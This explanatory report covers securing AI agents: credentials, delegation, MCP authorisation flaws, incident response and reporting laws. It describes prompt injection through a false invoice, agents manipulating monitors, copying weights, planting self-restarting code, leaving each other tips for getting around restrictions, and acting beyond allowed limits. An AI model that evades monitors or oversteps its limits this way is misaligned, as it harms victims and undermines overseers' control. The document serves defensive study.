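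An agent proves its identity through authentication. An API key, a long password for software, is weak proof because anyone with a copy can use it. A stronger method gives each agent a private cryptographic key that it never sends to anyone. The supplier sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the supplier checks the signature against the matching public key.

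The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), voluntary guidance written with agencies from four other countries, recommends giving each agent its own keys. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points to a standard that ties an access token to such a key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it, although one who controls the agent's computer may still be able to use the key there.

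According to NIST, people commonly give the agent their own password. If the clerk does this, the only way to shut out the agent is to change the clerk's password.

### Authorisation and delegation

Authorisation determines what an authenticated agent may do. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program have limited access to an account without the password. The clerk signs in on the supplier's website and approves the agent's request, and the website issues the agent a token. The token might allow orders under $500 but no changes to the account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permission for each action. If a service checks only when the agent starts up, an attacker may exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

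An attacker can also misuse an agent's permissions without stealing its credential. The guidance describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call the agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The false invoice works in much the same way, so authenticating the purchasing agent better would not stop it.

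Delegation passes some of an agent's authority to another agent. The purchasing agent could give the haulage agent a copy of its own credential, but the haulage agent could then order hinges too, and the supplier could not tell the two apart. A safer option would be for the supplier to issue a new credential that lets the haulage agent read this order and book one collection. The credential would name both agents and the furniture maker, and expire that evening. If the haulage agent passed part of the job to a third agent, it could pass on only permissions it already had.

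The Australian Signals Directorate says agents should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, for carrying this information along a chain of agents.

### How much can a thief do with a stolen credential?

A credential's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. The table covers the case where a thief steals the credential as soon as the supplier issues it, carries out 10 actions a minute, and goes unnoticed.

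| Credential valid for | Actions the thief can take | Credentials needed to cover 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 2,160 |
| 1 day | 14,400 | 90 |
| 90 days | 1,296,000 | 1 |

If the furniture maker notices the theft after two days and revokes the 90-day credential, the thief will already have taken 28,800 actions. The one-hour credential would have expired long before then.

The number of actions an agent takes only roughly indicates the damage it does. PocketOS lost its database to a single deletion, so a one-hour credential would not have helped. A daily spending cap may protect the furniture maker better than a short-lived credential, since 600 fraudulent payments could bankrupt it.

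Short-lived credentials also have drawbacks. A company with 200 agents on one-hour credentials would need 432,000 of them every 90 days, so it has to automate renewal, as Let's Encrypt did for websites. If the system that issues them fails, every agent loses access within an hour. An agent may also lose access halfway through a task, after ordering the hinges but before booking the haulage. And each agent must prove that it is entitled to a new credential. If the proof is a permanent key stored on the same computer, a thief can steal the key and keep renewing the credential.

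NIST says the standards for short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist, but it finds that many developers still use long-lived keys because these are often the fastest way to get an agent working. It also finds that these developers often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### Why revocation can fail

Revoking a credential should make it stop working everywhere. Suppose the furniture maker revokes the purchasing agent's credential at noon. A thief might still have access at one o'clock for several reasons:

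- The supplier's server may check only that a token has a valid signature and has not expired. Unless it also asks the issuer whether the token has been revoked, every copy works until the expiry time.
- The server may have stored an earlier decision to allow access. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, cite research showing that MCP servers commonly reuse such decisions, whoever is making the request.
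- The haulage agent has its own credential, which may remain valid after the purchasing agent loses access.
- The thief may have used the original credential to create another, or to set up a rule that forwards the firm's email.
- Several agents may share one key. Revoking it would stop all of them, so the firm may hesitate.

A record of every delegation would show which other credentials to revoke. But the haulage company controls its own agent, so the furniture maker can only ask the company to stop it and the supplier to refuse its requests.

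### MCP's authorisation rules

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication, since people were expected mainly to run servers on their own computers. In March 2025, after people had begun to connect servers, MCP's maintainers added authorisation through OAuth for servers reached over the web. Zhou and colleagues describe this as mandatory and Bucknall and colleagues as optional, perhaps because a server did not need authorisation but had to use OAuth if it had any. In June the maintainers required servers to check that a token was meant for them, so that a token for one supplier's server would not work on another's.

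Under OAuth, a program has to register with a service before it can ask users for access. When it registers, it gives a return address, where the service will send a code after the user approves. The program then exchanges the code for a token. Developers usually register programs by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of agents and servers that have no prior connection. MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the program registers automatically.

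Many servers let anyone register any return address. An attacker could register a program with their own address and send the clerk a link to the supplier's real sign-in page. If the clerk signed in and approved the request, the server would send the code to the attacker, who could exchange it for access to the clerk's account.

Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in dynamic registration in 115 of the 119 servers they tested (96.6%). Of those, 114 accepted an arbitrary return address from an anonymous program. The researchers confirmed the flaws manually using their own accounts, without taking over anyone else's. They reported the problems to the suppliers and obtained nine CVE identifiers, seven of them for this flaw.

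The 96.6% figure covers only 119 MCP servers, about 5% of the 2,428 that Zhou and colleagues found using OAuth, although Bucknall and colleagues' summary could give the impression that it applies to all MCP servers with authorisation. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers offering dynamic registration, because they could not automate tests of the others. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be more secure than average. The study is good evidence that developers often implement dynamic registration badly, but it does not show how common the flaw is among other servers.

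Its wider survey found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, of which 40.55% required no authentication. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 internal company records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The survey relied on search engines that index connected machines, so it would have missed servers on private networks.

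In November 2025 MCP's maintainers began to prefer a different registration method. The program's developer publishes a file containing the program's details, and the file's web address serves as the program's identifier. The server reads the details from that file, and an attacker can't add a return address to a file on somebody else's website. But servers may still offer dynamic registration to support older programs, and those that accept any return address remain vulnerable.

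### Official guidance and agent registries

The US government is still working out how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should issue and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action, and how a company can give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will do.

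Booth and colleagues propose to build an example system from commercial products and publish a practical guide. They are considering OAuth; SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, a standard that could be used to create and remove agents' identities across many systems. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the furniture maker manage its own agent, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to trust an unknown seller's agent.

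The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments but still lists the project as soliciting them.

The joint guidance gives companies more to act on now. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Besides advising on keys and delegation, the guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the purchasing agent could check stock and draft orders, but a person should probably pay the invoices.

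The guidance also recommends a trusted registry, which lists a company's agents with their keys and permitted roles. The company regularly compares the list with the agents that are running, and its systems refuse any unlisted key. NIST reports that many technology vendors are building such products. A registry could stop some of the unknown agents that companies keep discovering, but not one that uses an employee's login.

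The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers. It can help the furniture maker find a supplier's tools, but it does not identify agents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the registry relies on its community for moderation and that checks such as scanning servers' code are left to later versions. A listing is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

Consumers' agents are harder to identify, because a shop has little control over what its customers use. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for sign-in methods, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents their own means of authentication, tied to a user's identity.

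### Objections to agent identifiers

An identifier that follows an agent from site to site reveals what its user is doing. This matters little when the furniture maker buys hinges from a supplier that already knows its customers, but much more when someone's agent researches an illness or sends documents to a journalist. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could put people in danger and discourage whistleblowing. Leaked records could also show attackers which websites an agent often visits, and so where to plant a prompt injection.

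Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' names and reveal them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary would then hold a very sensitive database, and they leave open who should have access to it. It would help to ask for identification only where there is a good reason, such as when an agent makes a payment, and to let agents read public pages anonymously.

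Small developers may have trouble meeting identity requirements. Dynamic registration has flaws, but it let an unknown developer's program connect without anyone's approval. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers accept only return addresses that fit an approved pattern, which would block the attack but could also shut out newcomers. Under MCP's newer method, a developer needs only a website and a small file.

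Certifying how an agent behaves would cost more than identifying it, because somebody has to examine the agent. The certificate may also be worthless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Criminals can refuse to identify their agents, give them another agent's stolen identity or pass them off as human. Tests meant to tell people from machines, such as CAPTCHAs, are unreliable. A bank can refuse payments from anyone it can't identify, but a public website can't turn away every anonymous visitor without losing many of its human readers.

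Identifiers are more useful when the operator is careless than when it is malicious. If OpenAI's network had automatically labelled its agents' traffic with a contact address, Hugging Face might have been able to ask for help during the July attack, unless the agents had found a route that bypassed the label.

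## What should happen when an agent causes an incident?

When an agent causes an incident, somebody has to stop the agent, find out what it did, repair the damage and decide whether it may run again. Most of the routine that security teams already use for break-ins also works for agents. The two main differences are that an agent can cause an incident without any attacker, and that the effects can continue at other companies after someone has switched off the agent's computer.

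### The ordinary cycle of response

NIST has published advice on incident response since 1991, three years after the Morris worm, according to Nelson's workshop slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The current edition, SP 800-61 revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It is voluntary for private companies.

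The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: prepare; detect and analyse the incident; contain it, remove its cause and recover; and review what happened. At the time, a separate team could usually finish the work within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues say that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so response has to be part of how a company manages risk every day.

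Revision 3 therefore uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security goals. Under Govern, Identify and Protect, the company prepares by setting its policy, learning what systems and risks it has, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

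CISA responded this way in 2026, after its cloud keys were found in a public repository on a contractor's personal account. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that the agency hid the repository but kept a copy for investigators. It also took its development environment offline, replaced the credentials and revoked the access of the person responsible.

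Revision 3 gives few detailed instructions, on the grounds that the details change too fast for a single document. It puts more emphasis on deciding in advance who may do what. For example, a company should know who has the authority to shut down a critical service, and its contracts should specify whether an outside provider may do so on its behalf. The furniture maker needs someone who is authorized to stop the purchasing agent and available to do it, including on weekends.

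### Control incidents and near misses

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks or imminently threatens to break the law or a security policy. The part about breaking laws and policies could cover an agent that breaks the rules of the organization using it. But in all of Nelson and colleagues' examples, an attacker targets the system.

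The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 reverses this picture and treats the AI system as the source of the trouble. The National Law Review quotes its two new definitions:

- In an **SI control incident**, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".
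- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that stopped short of an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. Under the guidance, an agent that obeys a prompt injection is acting on instructions, so the event is not a control incident. The guidance's examples outside computer security include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. An event can also fit both descriptions, as in the July attack, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were the target.

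Raunak and Cihon (2026) make a similar but broader distinction in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop. They separate incidents in which AI is attacked from those in which its misuse or malfunction causes harm. For the first group, they use a definition from CISA's AI playbook that covers threats to the security of an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, and the information stored on them.

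The categories depend on who or what caused the action, so similar mistakes by the purchasing agent can be classified differently. The second and third rows use an example from Eurasia Review, in which an agent is allowed to compare offers but not place orders.

| Event | How the definitions would class it |
|---|---|
| A thief's email gets the agent to pay a false account | An attack on an AI system |
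| The agent may only compare offers, but places a large order to finish its task | A control incident |
| The agent attempts that order, and the supplier's server happens to be down | A control near miss |
| The agent may place orders, and misreads 400 hinges as 4,000 | A malfunction, but not a control incident unless it breached a limit |

### The ten practices of October 2026

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although deployers can use it too. Its ten practices fall into five stages.

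**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on machines they discard afterwards, and let it reach only listed network addresses. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these arrangements. Operators also need a fast way to shut an agent down, and they should look for ways it could keep itself running, such as planting code that starts it again later. They should pay particular attention to two channels, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running the model where nobody is monitoring it. The guidance also recommends drills, a scale for rating severity, a way for outsiders to report problems, and outside auditors. Work should start only once senior leaders accept the risk.

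**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should define what each agent may do and watch for behavior outside those limits. They should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. A monitor is often a language model that reads the agent's output, so the agent could write text that manipulates it. Under the guidance, operators should treat any agent output as a possible attack on the monitor.

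**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** Operators should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents, which may have the same fault. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitor failures, even if nobody has seen the agent do anything wrong. Investigators need the model's weights, the environment it worked in and its logs, including actions a safeguard refused. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one being investigated. Operators then revoke credentials, rebuild damaged systems and remove anything the agent left behind.

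**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, operators should rebuild from versions they know to be clean and confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work. They can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, penalising the model only when a monitor catches it breaking a rule may teach it to avoid the monitor rather than follow the rule. The guidance therefore calls for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

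**Report (practices 8, 9 and 10).** Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' incident responders. Operators should also meet any legal duty to report, voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA, and publish what they can.

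Much of this is ordinary security advice that any company could use against human intruders. The parts about monitors, copied weights and training are more specific to AI. The guidance draws partly on NIST's experience testing frontier models, but it was published in October, so it is too early to tell whether following it reduces harm.

### Stopping the purchasing agent

Suppose the hinge supplier calls on Wednesday about two unpaid invoices. The clerk traces the problem to the thief's Monday email with the false bank details. Since then, the purchasing agent has paid the thief $8,000 and scheduled another payment for Friday. At the thief's request, it has also set up a rule that forwards the supplier's messages to an outside address. The haulage company's agent holds a credential to collect the next order.

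The clerk first pauses the harness, so that the model can call no more tools. She does not wipe the computer, because it holds evidence. Taking the computer offline would achieve much the same as the pause, and neither would be enough:

| Place | What can still happen | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Friday's payment goes to the thief | The furniture maker or the bank |
| Email host | The rule keeps forwarding messages | The furniture maker or the email host |
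| Supplier's server | Someone with a copy of the agent's token places an order | The supplier |
| Haulage company | Its agent collects hinges under a suspect order | The haulage company, or the supplier by refusing the credential |

ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop raised the same problem and suggested containing an agent based on its permissions rather than the machine it runs on. For the furniture maker, this means going through the list of services the agent could use and revoking its credential at each one. The furniture maker then follows the record of delegations and asks the haulage company to pause its agent.

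The furniture maker may have to do this itself even if another company caused the leak. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article, sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, about a leak at OpenCode, a service for coding agents. The leak exposed some users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to request this.

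All this is much faster if the company has made the list beforehand. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises customers to catalogue every credential and delegation that an AI system uses. Saul also advises them to work out what they can isolate without stopping the business, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. But Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that a company that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. The furniture maker can probably let the clerk buy hinges by hand for a week, but a hospital might not be able to manage without its scheduling agent.

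### Evidence, money and the supplier

The furniture maker saves the thief's email, the agent's conversation, the descriptions of its tools and the harness log. Investigators need the originals because they can't count on reproducing the incident, as a model may respond differently the next time. ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control other important records. After the incident, the furniture maker has little bargaining power over these companies. Workshop participants wanted contracts to settle in advance which evidence a vendor must keep and when it must notify its customers.

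Revoking a credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. The furniture maker can cancel Friday's payment. It can ask the bank to recall the $8,000, but this may fail if the thief has moved the money. It may be able to return any unwanted hinges it has received if it pays the freight. Nobody can recall the forwarded emails, so the thief now knows the supplier's prices and what its invoices look like. The two companies can only make this knowledge less useful, for example by agreeing to confirm any change of bank details by telephone.

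The clerk should call the bank as soon as she has paused the agent, because the chance of recalling the payment falls with every hour. Meanwhile, a colleague should save the evidence on the agent's computer. The bank's log can wait, since it will still be there next week. The clerk should also tell the supplier straight away, using a telephone number she had before Monday, so that it can warn other customers who may have received the same email.

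### Conditions for restarting

The furniture maker should not switch the agent back on just because the clerk has deleted the email. A reasonable set of conditions, adapted from the October guidance, would be:

- The agent has new credentials with narrower permissions, and each service has refused the old ones in a test.
- Staff have checked every payment, order and email rule since Monday.
- The bank or the harness holds any payment to a new account until a person approves it.
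- The agent has faced the thief's email again in a test environment with no real money, and the new controls stopped the payment.
- A named manager has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The replay is useful but can mislead. Suppose the agent would still fall for the email one time in 20. The chance that it passes ten replays in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten passes would be weak evidence that the problem is fixed. It would pass even 60 in a row about 5% of the time. A rule that blocks payments to unapproved accounts is easier to verify, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The furniture maker should test that rule directly, including with a payment request that the agent did not write.

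### Can an agent clean up after itself?

People may be too slow to contain an agent that acts in seconds, so some researchers want to automate the response. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built what they call the first incident response framework for language model agents. Each rule consists of a tool that triggers a check, a plain-language description of what would count as an incident, and instructions for repairing it. One rule, triggered whenever the agent runs code, checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent must delete the copy and look for others.

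The agent checks for incidents after every use of the tool. If it finds one, it carries out the repair and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar future plans before the agent can act on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three agents running on GPT-5: one that wrote code, one that handled objects in a simulated home, and one that used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing test collections and judged the results by hand. They counted only the tasks in which the agent actually did something harmful. The totals across their categories are:

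| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Future repeats blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The coding agent's perfect repair score leaves out nearly four-fifths of its incidents. The researchers classed 18 of the 25 types of coding incident as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. They seem to have used the label loosely, since it also covers coding mistakes that a programmer could correct. Still, deletion and disclosure are among the main harms coding agents have caused in practice, and in those cases AIR could only try to prevent the same thing from happening again.

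AIR is also slow. Its check took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and the repair another 11 to 26. AIR looks for incidents after a tool has run, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds. The checks also made harmless tasks take about 40% longer for the two agents on which the researchers measured this.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging, but a sample this small can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. At a company with a million runs a day, that rate could produce up to about 30,000 false alarms daily. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, so AIR had few chances to wrongly interrupt a successful one.

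For the main results, the researchers wrote rules using the test collections' descriptions of each risk. A company would not have such a precise description of its next incident. Rules that GPT-5 wrote from a few examples detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but some rules were too narrow and others proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR also relies on the agent to recognise and repair its own mistake. This may work for an honest error, but it is a poor choice if the agent has been ignoring its limits or is still following an attacker's email. For control incidents, the October guidance instead calls for shutting the agent down and having people and unrelated models check the facts. In the purchasing case, it would be safer for separate software with its own credentials to cancel Friday's payment. The AIR study did not test incidents that cross company boundaries,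 where the agent's own tools might not be able to repair the damage.

### Does the October guidance neglect victims?

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says that it does. About half of the roughly 30 incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. One practice is for developers to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves victims to find and remove everything else, including any access permissions the agent created, software it published or notes it left for other agents.

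This is a fair description of what victims still need, but it is less fair as a criticism of the document. The agencies wrote it particularly for work on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, The Vanguard USA reports. Preventing those agents from escaping helps potential victims, and so does telling developers to share timelines and transcripts with victims. An organisation that an agent has broken into can also use SP 800-61 revision 3, since to that organisation the event is an ordinary intrusion. The government has not yet published comparable advice for the many companies that only use agents. The gap is real, although the executive's company would benefit from demand for such protection.

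Excluding prompt injection also suits the guidance's purpose. If an attacker misled the agent, the operator can look for the attacker and restrict what the agent reads. If nobody misled it, other copies may do the same thing, and the developer may have to change the model's training. Mixing the two in one collection of reports would make it harder to learn how often agents breach their limits on their own.

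The distinction is hard to apply. BeyondTrust's article, as Lebanon24 relays it, points out that responders usually don't know the cause when an incident begins. They know only which identity acted, what permissions it had and what it did. The clerk would pause the purchasing agent and call the bank in either case, so she can classify the incident later. Some cases may remain unclear even then. On DSEwiki, OpenAI's agents left each other tips for getting around restrictions. No operator had told an agent to follow such a tip, but it isn't obvious whether another agent counts as an "adversarial source".

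The exclusion could do more harm if people use the definition outside its original setting. The National Law Review expects the definition to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If the furniture maker's contract required the vendor to report only "control incidents", the vendor might not have to mention that a prompt injection had emptied another customer's account.

The two security vendors disagree about TechRadar's other complaint, that the guidance omits identity from its list of things to monitor. BeyondTrust considers identity the guidance's strongest subject, though the guidance rarely uses the word. Both have a point, because the guidance covers identity mainly through its advice on access and credentials. It also refers readers to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response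 Practices*.

### Guidance for deployers and NIST's next steps

The furniture maker might get more direct help from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), a non-binding framework from an industry group. It follows SP 800-61 revision 3 and separates the responsibilities of companies that provide AI from those of companies that use it. It also covers staff training and communication with regulators. CISA's playbook, also non-binding, has the narrower aim of helping companies and the government share information about attacks on AI systems. It would be relevant to the thief's email, but much less so to an agent that placed an unauthorised order by itself.

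NIST plans to fill some of the gaps. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop and says the traditional response cycle "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, such as the purchasing agent's order for 4,000 hinges.

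NIST also plans to set up a community where companies, researchers and civil society groups can exchange lessons and practise responding to agent failures. A smaller task group will bring together organisations that build and test highly capable agents. Other work would examine what AI systems should log, how responders can trace an agent's actions, and which technical details they need to share. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines for these documents.

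## Who must be told about an incident, and who learns from it?

By Wednesday afternoon, the furniture maker knows that its purchasing agent has paid a thief $8,000 and forwarded the hinge supplier's emails to an outside address. Four groups might want to hear about this, for different reasons:

- The people harmed need to protect themselves. The supplier can warn its other customers, and anyone whose details were in the emails can watch for fraud.
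- An authority needs to see whether a problem is spreading and whether companies are dealing with it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning and accountability as aims of reporting.
- Peers, such as other manufacturers with purchasing agents, can use the technical details to block the same email. They don't need to know who fell for it.
- The public, including researchers and future customers, can compare incidents and judge how companies handle them.

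Telling one group about an incident rarely makes up for not telling another. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't alert a supplier whose prices have leaked, and a warning shared among peer companies reaches only those companies. A blog post could reach everyone, but perhaps too late to recover stolen money, and too much detail would help other thieves.

### Three reporting laws compared

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law with deadlines for reporting serious AI failures to an authority.

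| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
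| Usual recipient | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In effect | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

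*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty, but the duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, whatever an agent built on the model is used for. The Act has a voluntary code of practice for these providers. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which would commit signatories to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident.

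California and New York use the same four triggers, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
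- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

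The two states differ more on timing. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue, as noted by IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance.

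### Would these laws catch an ordinary deployer's incident?

None of these laws would require the furniture maker to report the false invoice, because it did not train a frontier model, its agent is probably not a high-risk system, and the $8,000 loss is far below every threshold. They probably would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database either, even though it stranded other companies' customers.

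The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so only the fourth state trigger seems relevant. Whether it applies would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to elicit deception. Lawyers could argue either side, which is a weakness in a rule meant to produce a report within days.

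Ordinary deployers still have duties under older laws. For example, a European furniture maker might have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority if the forwarded emails contained personal data. That duty applies only when personal data is involved, so it would not cover an agent that ordered 4,000 hinges by mistake. The October 2026 guidance asks companies to report control incidents and near misses to US agencies, but it is voluntary.

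### How long do companies take to disclose incidents?

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. It listed 59 on 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an incident's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%.

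Manifold benefits if companies worry about agents, and it decided what counted as full disclosure. The ledger also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the true typical delay could be much longer. But the 70 days include any time before the company noticed the problem, so companies may typically have known about an incident for less time than that before disclosing it.

A notification deadline would shorten the time a developer spends investigating an incident and deciding whom to tell, but not the time it takes to detect one. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the invented police tip, so a deadline would not have helped before then. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, and Google took four months to confirm Gemini's breaches, but TechRadar does not report how much of either delay came before detection.

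A company can announce an incident before it has all the facts. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days after the attack ended, before anyone had identified the agents. It had an easier task than OpenAI in one respect, because it was reporting on its own systems, while OpenAI first had to work out which outsiders its agents had reached.

Security managers interviewed by IT Brew disagreed more about the order of disclosure steps than about their speed. Hal Lonas of the identity company Trulioo said 70 days was a long time, but accepted that a company may need time to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti suggested CVE entries as a model and said companies may need to contact users before going public. Waiting for a fix makes sense when publication would expose others to attack, but it is a poor reason to delay telling a company that has already been breached,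 because that company needs to revoke credentials and save its logs.

### What should a report on an agent contain?

The official forms in California and New York have to include only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. This may be enough to alert an official, but not to find out why an agent failed.

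Sidhu and colleagues found that reporting schemes differ in how much detail they collect. The European Commission's draft template identifies the product and its software version, then has open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" The OECD's framework covers the system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted, which are more useful details when the incident involves an agent.

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes and work back to the evidence. They describe three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training or a fault in the harness. Contextual factors include an unclear task, excessive access, or a malicious email. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. (The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks like a person.)

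One incident can involve all three. The purchasing agent read a false email, misjudged it, and worked in a harness that let it pay a new account without approval. A useful report would therefore include:

- The exact model and harness versions, and settings such as how much randomness the model used. Investigators need these to try to reproduce the failure and to connect it with others involving the same version.
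- A redacted log of the clerk's instructions, the thief's email, the tool calls and their results.
- Each tool's name and version, what it allowed the agent to do, and what credentials it required.
- The limits on the agent's task, how the company detected and contained the incident, who else it affected, and what had to change before the agent restarted.

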